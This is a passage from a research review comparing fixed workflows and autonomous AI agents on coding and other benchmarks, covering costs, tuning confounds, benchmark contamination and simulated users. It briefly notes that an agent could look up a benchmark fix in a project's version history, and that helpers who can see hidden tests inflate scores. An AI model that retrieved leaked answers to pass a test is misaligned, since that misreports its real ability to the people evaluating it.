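Agentless builds its file skeletons with a Python parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts. When Yang and colleagues substituted an off-the-shelf JavaScript parser, Agentless resolved none of the practice issues. They then spent 15 hours writing a new parser and also rewrote the prompts. They report that Agentless still resolved an average of only 3.9% of issues, against 11.5% for SWE-agent, although the two scores they list for Agentless, 3.1% with GPT-4o and 6.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average about 4.7%. A single model call with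 retrieved files averaged 5.5%, so Agentless had no clear advantage over the simplest design on this benchmark.

In one of the failures, the bug was in a component called Tab, written in a compact style that is common in JavaScript but has no close equivalent in Python. The pipeline's search stage did not recognise Tab as a component, so the model never saw the existing code and wrote a new Tab from scratch. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the raw code, it picked out the right component, so the workflow had prevented the model from finding a bug it was able to find.

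The agent cost more to run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original SWE-agent resolved 12.2% of issues at $1.52 per issue attempted, while Agentless resolved 6.2% at $0.42. If compute were the only cost, the agent would have the higher net value once a resolved issue was worth more than about $18. Savings from the pipeline would also have to cover the cost of the 15 hours of programming.

The size of the gap may overstate SWE-agent's advantage. Several of the researchers had also built SWE-agent, and the developers of Agentless had compiled the comparison on Lite, so each design came out ahead in a comparison by its own developers. The version of Agentless that Yang and colleagues adapted also chose its patch by vote, without the reproduction tests that later improved its results substantially. They did consult one of its developers, though, and they gave up on adapting two other pipeline-like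 systems because those depended too heavily on Python.

SWE-bench-Live tests transfer to new projects within Python. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, collected 1,319 issues from 93 projects, all created since January 2024, and planned to add more each month. They ran four models in three harnesses on a subset of 300 issues, with these resolve rates:

| Model | OpenHands | SWE-agent | Agentless, without re-ranking |
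|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3% | 16.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.7% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0% | 15.3% | 13.3% |

Among the three harnesses, the pipeline came first with GPT-4o and last with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Zhang and colleagues used a reduced version of the pipeline, Agentless. They generated one patch per issue and left out the re-ranking stage, because running each project's tests inside the pipeline would have required a lot of extra engineering. In the original experiments on Lite, removing just the test-based filters reduced the number of issues Agentless fixed by a fifth. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32% of the pipeline's patches could not be applied to the code. Filtering 40 candidates would probably have removed many of those. The agents, by contrast, had a command line and up to 60 or 100 steps in which to test and correct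 their work. The table therefore compares full agents with a reduced pipeline, and probably overstates the performance lost by using the complete pipeline instead of an agent. Other researchers have run both designs with the model Kimi K2 and on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages.

### Minimal harnesses and phased agents

Agents led the field by late 2026, with much simpler harnesses than those of 2024. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranked Claude Opus 5 first on 1 September 2026 with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. All three ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a command line. Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per issue and used about 1.09 million tokens, about 14 times as many as Agentless used in 2024.

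One explanation is that developers now train models to work in such loops. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes how planning, tool use and error recovery have moved from the harness into the model's training. If so, testing both designs with the same model is no longer a neutral comparison, because the model has been trained for one of them.

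It is hard to say whether a strict pipeline could still compete with agents. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) classifies 80 approaches submitted up to July 2025, from fixed sequences to fully autonomous agents, and finds that no single architecture was consistently on top. Agentless had fallen well behind by then, with 50.8% on Verified against 75.2% for the leader. However, that score came from a 2024 model, so the 46 points between it and Claude Opus 5 reflect progress in models as well as any difference in design. Current rankings offer little evidence either, because SWE-bench's default table now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms, which excludes pipelines. Pipelines have largely dropped out of the competition, but none of these results shows one losing to an agent when using a current model. Their methods are still used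 in hybrids and in training models such as Kimi-Dev.

Fujitsu's Kozuchi Agent is one such hybrid. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) divided mini-SWE-agent's work into eight phases, which include reproducing the issue, writing a failing test, finding the code, fixing it and verifying the patch. The model chooses its own commands within a phase, but the harness controls which phases can follow, including where to go when one fails. Martinez and Franch call this scaffolded execution, which falls between a fixed workflow and an autonomous agent.

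Kozuchi Agent resolved 374 of the 500 Verified issues (74.8%) using Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Much like Agentless, it produced eight candidate patches per issue and chose among them with tests the model had written. Each run also supplied tests for judging the other runs' patches. Single runs resolved between 334 and 343 issues, so repetition and selection account for more than 30 of the total. 408 issues were resolved by at least one of the eight runs.

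The same harness, unchanged, resolved 41 of 128 issues in Java, so it avoided the trouble that Agentless had with JavaScript. Bahrami and colleagues did not run the model without the phases, so it is unknown how much the phases contributed. Such a run would be a nearly ideal way to measure the architecture's effect on performance, because the model and command loop would stay the same.

Developers can also limit an agent by taking away some of its tools. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested this in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* In July 2026, they gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.5, 100 SWE-bench issues and 93 self-contained computing tasks each, three times. In one condition, the agent had its usual tools. In another, it could edit files only through the command line. In the third, it had a single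 tool, which ran whatever code the model wrote.

Pass rates with the single tool stayed within three percentage points of those with the cheapest alternative, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Costs varied much more. On SWE-bench issues, the single tool made Codex 19.9% cheaper, partly because one script could replace several lookups. It made Claude Code 14.4% more expensive, though that difference could be due to chance, and most of it came from failed runs.

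The experiment suggests that specialised tools contribute little to current agents' success. In 2024, by contrast, SWE-agent's purpose-built commands added 10.7 percentage points over a plain command line. The experiment does not measure architectural cost, because the model still chose every step, and a tool that runs arbitrary code barely restricts what it can do.

### What Verified can still measure

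A system that scores 97% on Verified leaves only 15 issues unresolved. To count as better under the significance test described earlier, a rival would have to resolve at least six of those 15 and still resolve all the others. The benchmark could still show that a pipeline was far behind, but it could not rank two good designs on the strongest models. Scores also depend on the test conditions. Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computing environments and token limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* page in February 2026, and its results improved significantly.

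Leaked solutions are a more serious problem. The issues and their fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark has become increasingly contaminated this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* adds that OpenAI found three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, that could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory.

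Leaked fixes can distort a comparison of architectures even when both designs use the same model. A model that has memorized a fix can produce it with less exploration of the project, so a pipeline with a weak search stage may score as well as an agent. An agent with a command line may also be able to look up the fix in the project's version history. Yang, Yu and Desell deleted that history before each run. The model in Agentless cannot search the history, because the program selects what it reads.

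Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how much SWE-bench Verified overstates the performance of current systems. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live under the same settings. It resolved 23.0% of the new issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of the others, so familiarity with the projects explains little of the drop. Some of the rest may come from memorised fixes, and some from human checks, which removed unclear issues from Verified but not from SWE-bench-Live.

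Even a patch that the model worked out for itself may not be good enough to use. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites a study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. The paper's own analysis covers 18 models in GitHub's Copilot agent, with resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified from 64.0% to 89.4%. On average, 11% of the separate blocks of code in a successful patch could be removed without causing a test to fail, and most of those blocks changed how the program behaved. The resolve rate doesn't account for the time a reviewer would need to read them.

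In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A pipeline would therefore need a search stage that works in all four languages. The new benchmark may not stay informative for long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

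## Same-model comparisons on other kinds of work

Few researchers outside software repair have run a fixed workflow and an agent on the same model. The broadest comparison, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, came mainly from Carnegie Mellon University in June 2026. Kumar, Lei and colleagues ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks, including answering questions about company accounts, calculating baggage fees and income tax, planning trips, solving murder mysteries and serving an online shop's customers. They knew of no earlier study that had engineered such systems across many benchmarks in a common harness.

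### Three designs on nineteen tasks

Each task came with a set of tools, some of which were ordinary programs and others what Kumar and colleagues call pseudo-tools. A pseudo-tool looks like a program from the outside, but it passes one sub-task, with only the text it needs, to a fresh call of the model. In the first design, Python code called the tools in an order a programmer had chosen. The second design gave the same tools to an agent. The third design called the model once, with the agent's prompt and no tools.

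The agent ran in a ReAct loop, a 2023 pattern whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". It works like the usual agent loop, except that before each tool call the model writes a short thought about what to do next. That thought stays in the record the model reads at every later step.

One group of tasks involves calculating a patient's score on a clinical formula. The agent had three tools, one to identify the formula, one to extract the patient's values from the notes, and one to do the calculation. A fixed workflow would call them in that order every time. A ReAct agent can return to the notes when a value is missing, but it has to reprocess the growing record at every step. The two designs were almost equally accurate on these tasks (0.81 for the workflow and 0.82 for the agent), but the agent cost eight times as much.

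The table shows the share of correct answers on seven of the tasks and the averages for the whole set. The last column shows results for a single call with a prompt the researchers tuned by hand.

| Task | Workflow | ReAct agent | Single call | Tuned single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Hospital records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
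| Clinical formulas | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Questions about a small table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.56** | **0.47** | **0.56** |
| **Cost per 100 tasks** | **$0.70** | **$1.66** | **$0.44** | **$0.46** |

The agent cost more than the workflow on all 19 tasks. The workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the agent on 7, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time if each were equally likely to lead. The margins favour the workflow more clearly, since it led by more than nine points on seven tasks and the agent never did. Without the company accounts and income tax tasks, the workflow's average lead falls from eight points to four.

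The agent's lead in retail is weaker evidence than it looks, because it succeeded in 30 of 54 conversations (0.56) and the workflow in 28 (0.52). If the lead is real and compute is the only cost, the agent is worth its higher price once a resolved conversation is worth about 60 cents. An agent would also be expected to do well in retail, because nobody can predict what a customer will say next. The workflow partly made up for this with a model call that chose among several prewritten routes.

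Two of the 19 tasks required tools. The hospital test requires a system to look up and enter data in an electronic record, so both single-call designs, which had no tools, scored zero. In the shop, a single call could not look up or change an order. Tools were often unnecessary on the other 17 tasks, where the tuned single call averaged 0.62, the workflow 0.63 and the agent 0.55. Per hundred tasks, the single call cost $0.35, the workflow $0.46 and the agent $1.40. Much of the benefit of tuning came from instructions that suggested a procedure to follow, so some of the programmer's work had moved from the code into the prompt. Without such instructions, the average over all 19 tasks was 0.50.

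Kumar and colleagues also tested a design between the workflow and the agent. The model wrote a complete program of tool calls for each case, which then ran without revision. These programs averaged 0.49, which was 0.07 below the ReAct agent. The difference is a rough measure of what an agent gains by seeing each result before choosing the next step. The agent did much better than the programs in retail (0.56 against 0.15) but worse on income tax (0.15 against 0.43).

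### How much of the result is tuning

The co-authors spent about six weeks on the workflows, each taking one to three benchmarks and trying out tools, loops and prompts on practice data. The ReAct agent in the main comparison used the finished tools but ran on a default prompt that the software generated from a task description. Kumar and colleagues chose this design to remove only the programmer's ordering of the steps. Their result therefore shows how much that ordering mattered for an otherwise untuned agent, and it might have been different if a team had also spent six weeks on the agent.

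The loop seems to have worked badly. On seven tasks the agent scored lower than the same model with the same prompt and no tools. The worst case was FinQA, where the agent scored 0.32 and the model without tools scored 0.62. Kumar and colleagues report that tool calls often failed because the model had written them incorrectly. Gwern's proof assumes an agent that has learned when acting does not help, and this one evidently had not. If it had answered directly on those seven tasks, it would have averaged 0.61 and closed most of the gap with the workflow. Nobody could have known in advance which seven to choose, but a better prompt might have achieved part of that gain.

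Better tools helped too. For eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues had a model read the records of earlier runs, identify recurring reasoning steps, and turn the most common ones into new pseudo-tools. A ReAct agent averaged 0.44 with the hand-made tools and 0.54 with the new ones, close to the hand-built workflow's 0.55. Its cost per hundred tasks rose from $1.15 to $11.17, largely because it reached $68.40 on one task about the rules of professional basketball.

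The workflows could also be improved. In another experiment, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly rewrote a workflow after looking at its failures. The best combination of automatically improved workflow and tools averaged 0.76 on the same eight tasks. That average is partly misleading, because on three tasks the rewriting process found ordinary code that solved the puzzles without calling a model.

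Three logic puzzles, including the murder mysteries, had no such shortcut, and they offer the closest thing to a fair comparison between tuned designs. The agent with learned tools had an average accuracy of 0.71 at $3.48 per hundred, and the rewritten workflow with hand-made tools averaged 0.73 at $0.37. The workflow's score is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked its best version using the same data they scored it on. Even so, the accuracy gap had nearly disappeared, while the agent still cost about nine times as much.

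Another reservation is that the study used DeepSeek-V3.1, which was not a frontier model when the study appeared. A ReAct agent relies on its model to write a valid request at every turn, so a stronger model would probably waste fewer calls, although it would also improve the workflow's individual steps.

### Agents that wrote scheduling programs

In production scheduling, the more agentic designs did much better. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave models a plain description of a factory or warehouse, such as a bottling line that needs cleaning whenever the flavour changes. Each model had to write a program that passes the problem to CP Optimizer, a commercial solver. An attempt counted as correct only if the program ran without changes and reached the researchers' own reference result.

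Three models attempted each of six problems three times in each design, making 54 attempts per design. A direct call succeeded in 14.8% of attempts, a single agent in 33.3%, and a system of two agents in 59.3%. All three models did best with two agents.

Both agent designs could search the solver's manual and its worked examples, and the direct call could not, so this comparison changed the available information along with the architecture. To see how much this mattered, the researchers corrected each program's coding errors by hand without changing its mathematics. The direct call then reached the right result in 68.5% of attempts, and each agent design did in 77.8%. So the direct call usually modeled the factory correctly but often used the solver's functions incorrectly. A program that looked up the relevant pages and pasted them into the prompt might have fixed many of those errors without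 an agent, but the experiment didn't test this.

The best design, the "multi-agent" system, was also less autonomous than its name suggests, because the software fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent with no tools wrote the mathematical formulation, then a second looked up the functions and wrote the program. This system scored 26 points higher than the single agent, which was free to mix the two jobs, and used 66% more tokens. The result supports putting a fixed structure around an agent at least as much as it supports autonomy. None of the agents could run its program and correct it, so the experiment did not test one of the main advantages an agent might have.

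The direct call used about 12,000 tokens per attempt, the single agent 0.44 million and the pair 0.73 million. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly 81,000, 1.3 million and 1.2 million tokens per correct program. By that measure the direct call needed about one-fifteenth as many tokens as the pair, but repeated attempts might not have helped, since GPT-5's direct calls failed all nine times on the three factory-floor problems. Token counts also exaggerate the difference in price, because 96% of the agents' tokens were input, much of it repeated text of the kind providers discount.

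### Fixed stages against free choice

A fixed order also helped on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require looking things up, inspecting files and using tools. Fu and colleagues tested Jarvis, a system that always plans, assigns the work, carries it out and writes the answer, in that order. With GPT-4.1, it answered 46.7% correctly, compared with 37.6% for a single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. On their ten other benchmarks, which mostly test reasoning and coding, Jarvis scored seven points lower than the same agent but used little more than a third as many tokens. This pattern is surprising, because GAIA looks like work that should reward free exploration. However, the GAIA figures come from one run, and Jarvis can still create new workers to suit the question.

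A smaller test found no difference in accuracy. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* describes a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on errors in supplier invoices. One design passed each invoice through its steps in a fixed order. The other had a supervisor that checked each output and could send it back for another attempt. Both resolved the same cases among 44 test invoices, but the supervised design took longer and used more computation. Teo notes that the errors in these invoices were clearly defined and that a second attempt might matter more on ambiguous ones.

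### Classical texts and their translations

*When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) found that whether agents helped depended on the size of the input. The task was to match each segment of a text in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew or Tibetan with the corresponding part of an English translation. One model, Muse Spark 1.3, did this either in a single call or as an agent that could write code and check the format of its answer. In a third design, a different model audited the agent's work, and the agent could then revise it.

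On 452 fairly short texts, the single call recovered 93.4% of the human editors' matches and the agent 93.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent was more reliable at reproducing the English exactly, which the task required. Fifteen of the single call's answers had small faults, such as an added quotation mark or a missing hyphen. All of the agent's answers were valid, because it nearly always copied the English with code instead of retyping it. If invalid answers score zero, the single call drops to 86.6% and the agent leads by seven points. A bounded design could also copy text with code, for instance by asking the model only for the positions where each passage begins and ends.

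The whole set cost $1.16 with single calls and the equivalent of $2.03 with the agent. Adding the auditor raised the cost to $6.02 and produced a net gain of three segments out of 9,833.

The result was different for ten longer Pāli discourses with the translator's notes included. The single call recovered 71.5% of the matches, the agent 84.3%, and the agent with an auditor 92.1%. Almost all of the difference came from the three longest discourses. In one of them, the auditor found that the English for 63 consecutive segments was shifted by one position, an error that is easy to see on a second reading.

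Metzger then cut the same discourses into chunks of about 850 words, and all three designs recovered between 93% and 94%. A fixed workflow can also split a document, so the agent's advantage may have come from the other designs' lack of a splitting step. But Metzger used the editors' own alignment to find the right English for each chunk. A real workflow would have to find it unaided, and would lose whatever it put in the wrong chunk. On these discourses, a bounded design would probably trail the agent by between 0 and 21 points, depending on how well it can split them.

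### A script with no model, and agents with fuller instructions

For some work, the most bounded option uses no language model. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built two automated versions of a Brazilian doctor's routine of downloading breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website. One used robotic process automation, in which a script repeats a prewritten series of clicks and searches. The other used an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. The agent decided how to move around the site but used much of the script's code to select reports.

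Both versions processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. In deciding whether to download a report, the script made 5 errors (98.9% accuracy) and the agent made 16 (96.5%). The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.030 per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost $0.187. The agent was also less consistent, missing five reports in the first round and none in the second.

The website's layout did not change during the study, which favored the script. The usual argument for an agent is that it can cope with a redesign that would break a script. At $60 an hour, one hour of a programmer's time would cancel the script's savings on about 380 reports. A clinic that fetches 70 reports a month from a site that changes every quarter might therefore be better off with the agent, if the agent can handle the changes. Schulz and colleagues could not test whether it can.

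*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) varied how much the instructions left for the agent to work out. It includes 12 tasks for a wealth manager's assistant, each with a short "high-autonomy" brief and a detailed "low-autonomy" one. One task was to compare the beneficiaries listed in a client database with those in a trust deed. Its detailed brief added the locations of local copies, five numbered steps and an extra column for the results.

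With GPT-4o, the agent passed 49.0% of the graders' checks on the short briefs and 69.4% on the detailed ones. It completed two of the 12 tasks with short briefs and four with detailed ones. The average cost per run fell slightly, from $0.137 to $0.124, because the agent wasted less effort looking for files. All of the improvement came from calculation and analysis tasks. The score on tasks that ended with sending a message or arranging a meeting stayed at about 35%, because the agent kept failing to operate the other programs.

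The two conditions differed in how much the model knew at the start. Milsom describes the result as an effect of autonomy, but the model chose its own actions in both. The experiment is still relevant to architectural cost because a workflow's programmer supplies the same kind of knowledge when deciding which file to open and which formula to apply. A fair comparison would give the agent that knowledge too. The time someone spends writing the detailed brief should also be counted in the human effort for either design.

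### One agent in two harnesses

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect performance when the architecture stays the same. It consists of simple puzzle games that come with no rules or stated goal, so a player has to act to learn anything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 in a second harness, which preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

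Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect from the same kind of change with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap persisted in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026, it became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so in the adapted harness and scored 70.3% in the standard one.

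Both arms were agents, so these results don't measure architectural cost. They do show that changing how the same agent handles memory can shift its score by 30 points or more, nearly four times the average gap between workflow and agent in the Carnegie Mellon study. An evaluator who ran an agent in the worse harness could mistake the lower score for a weakness of agents in general. The same mistake is possible with a workflow that has a poor search step, as with Agentless when it was moved to JavaScript. Equal tuning therefore has to cover an agent's memory settings as well as its prompt and tools.

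The studies measure quality in different ways, so scores are comparable only within a row. Each row lists results and costs in the same order as the arms.

| Study | Model | Arms | Quality | Cost | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 19 tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Workflow; ReAct agent; single call | 0.64; 0.56; 0.47 correct | $0.70; $1.66; $0.44 per 100 tasks | Six weeks of tuning for the workflows, a default prompt for the agent |
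| Fu and colleagues, GAIA | GPT-4.1 | Fixed stages; single agent | 46.7%; 37.6% correct | 332,000; 460,000 tokens per question | One run; the fixed stages can create new workers |
| Teo, invoices | Same models in both arms | Fixed order; supervisor that can send work back | Equal on 44 invoices | Higher for the supervisor | Only clearly defined errors |
| Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, scheduling | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, pooled | Single call; one agent; two agents in fixed order | 14.8%; 33.3%; 59.3% correct | 12,000; 0.44 million; 0.73 million tokens per attempt | Only the agents could read the solver's manual |
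| Metzger, short texts | Muse Spark 1.3 | Single call; agent | 93.4%; 93.9% of matches | $1.16; $2.03 for 452 texts | The arms reached the model through different services |
| Metzger, long texts | Muse Spark 1.3, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as auditor | Single call; agent; agent with auditor | 71.5%; 84.3%; 92.1% of matches | – | Three documents account for nearly all of the gap |
| Schulz and colleagues, scan reports | None for the script; Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the agent | Script; agent | 98.9%; 96.5% of decisions correct | $0.030; $0.187 per report | No model in the script; a website that never changed |
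| Milsom, wealth management | GPT-4o | Agent with detailed brief; agent with short brief | 69.4%; 49.0% of checks passed | $0.124; $0.137 per run | Both arms are agents, and one has more information |
| ARC Prize, puzzle games | GPT-6 Astra | Agent in adapted harness; agent in standard harness | 99.9%; 62.7% | $19,000; $26,000 per test | Both arms are agents, with different memory |

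## Why most benchmarks cannot score a system that includes a person

All the systems compared so far ran without human help, so none of the results cover the bounded design in which a person approves each consequential step. The usual way of testing agents makes that design hard to include. An evaluator gives the system a complete task description and a starting environment, such as a folder of code. The system works alone until it stops or reaches a limit, and a program or judge then grades the result. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, note that most widely used coding benchmarks follow this pattern.

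Most benchmarks provide nobody to answer when an approval design asks whether it may apply a change. The evaluator can approve every request automatically, which turns the system into an autonomous agent, or leave the system waiting, which makes it fail. Even if the evaluator brings in a person, the benchmark has no place to record that person's time, so the terms for human time and delay in the net value formula stay empty. A benchmark with no role for a person can still meet strict standards, such as the requirements in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that success on a task depend on the ability being tested and that a passing grade mean success.

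The protocol also influences which tasks benchmarks include. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations and concluded that benchmark designers favour work whose instructions are easy to write down and whose results are easy to check. Most of the benchmark examples involve computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of management work is digital.

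### One task, two biases

In 2024, 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. Discarding these tasks makes sense for measuring what a model can do alone, but it also removes many tasks where asking a person a question would have helped.

One of OpenAI's examples of a flawed task comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that a function accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the setting work. The hidden test instead required a warning that the setting was unused and would later be removed, in wording the developers chose only after further discussion. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible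 for a system that had seen only the user's report.

Suppose an agent with an approval step proposes to make the setting work, and a maintainer replies that the maintainers would rather retire it. The exchange takes a minute and prevents a wrong fix. A benchmark that excludes such tasks leaves out this benefit and so overstates the architectural cost of the approval design.

An evaluator makes the opposite mistake by giving a helper access to the hidden test. The helper can then dictate the warning word for word, with no effort or delay. A real maintainer could not have dictated it before the discussion, so a realistic exchange would probably have led to the right kind of fix, but one that still failed the test.

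Well-informed helpers can raise scores a lot. The agent system described in *Magentic-UI* (2025) answered 30.3% of GAIA questions correctly alone and 51.9% when it could ask for help from a simulated user who had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested a GPT-5 agent on desktop computer tasks. Its success rate rose from 57.6% to 73.0% when a simulated user who could see the grading signals explained each failure and let it try again. Just telling the agent that it had failed raised the rate to 64.5%, so almost half of the gain came from retrying after learning the grade, which a real user might not know.

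Even a perfect helper is of little use to an agent that doesn't ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and removed, obscured or contradicted several necessary facts in each. Agents could ask for the missing facts, and a language model supplied a fact whenever a question matched it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the facts at the start, but only 39.3% when it had to ask. On the coding tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. These agents decided when to consult someone. A design that stops for approval at fixed points would depend less on that judgement, but the approver would have to notice what was missing. The benchmark penalises irrelevant questions but does not measure the time needed to answer relevant ones.

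### How closely simulated users match real ones

The best-known tests with a simulated person belong to the tau-bench family, which began in 2024. In the original, a language model plays an airline or online shop customer with a goal, such as returning an order. The customer talks to an agent that can look up records and must follow company policy, and a program then checks the final state of the database. This tests conversation, but the customer is part of the task whichever design the company uses. A test of an approval design would also need a supervisor who approves the return.

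*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on all 165 tasks and kept the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulators tended to volunteer all their details at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. A prompt written to correct the differences lowered one simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

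Zhou and colleagues also found that the automatic grade had little to do with whether customers thought they had been helped. Customers considered the task done in about 71% of the conversations that the automatic grader failed and 67% of those it passed. Replacing the simulator with real people would therefore not be enough to fix the benchmark.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and a GPT-4o agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave 18 of the tasks to real users. With Americans, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, and 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with them. Some of the second difference is expected, because an agent can fail five times in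 a row by chance. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), so no single simulated customer can represent both groups.

Simulating the user probably favours approval designs over agents that rarely ask, because a design that consults the user at every step has more chances to benefit from an unusually helpful simulated user. That would distort the measured gap between designs, which a uniform increase in scores would leave unchanged.

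Simulated programmers have similar flaws. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared simulated follow-up messages with those developers had written. A language model judged that about 60% of the simulated messages contained all of the developer's requirements, 30% contained some and 11% contained none. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), real users mostly forwarded error messages or complained that something did not work, while a simulated user diagnosed the code and prescribed the fix, which was part of the agent's job. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) proposes a stricter check that replays a session twice, once with an agent that repeats the actions the user objected to and once with an agent that avoids them. If the simulator is faithful, the session should go better with the second agent.

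### Users who interrupt and edit

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded sessions, people object to or redirect their coding agents in nearly every other turn. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated user on the most common type of user in that collection, a terse senior developer who keeps finding faults. In its 75 tasks, converted from three coding benchmarks, the simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files after each change, and reveals the remaining requirements a few at a time.

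Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the original tasks and 26.7% of the interactive ones, while its cost per task rose from $5.09 to $11.80. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its cost rose from $2.78 to $9.84. In the solo runs, the agent had the full specification from the start, so these differences don't measure the effect of involving a person. To measure that effect, an evaluator would give both systems the vague request and let only one consult the user. The simulator also caused some of the failures. About 12% of the labels that Raghavendra and colleagues assigned to failed runs were for a requirement the simulated user had never mentioned. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a similar framework, adds a separate component to check whether each simulated conversation was valid.

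Users also edit the code themselves, which Tan and colleagues found in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions. They built SWE-Touch to test how agents cope with these edits. While an agent works on an issue from SWE-bench Verified, the harness inserts a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the correct solution, along with a message attributing it to the user. Tan and colleagues checked that each edit would make even the reference fix fail. Across nine models, the average resolve rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, ranging from 1.3 for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the inserted code was still there at the end.

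The user in SWE-Touch is wrong by design, whereas the helper in HiL-Bench is always right. Both benchmarks help find weaknesses in agents, but neither estimates what an ordinary reviewer adds, because such a reviewer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and takes time either way.

### Studies with real people

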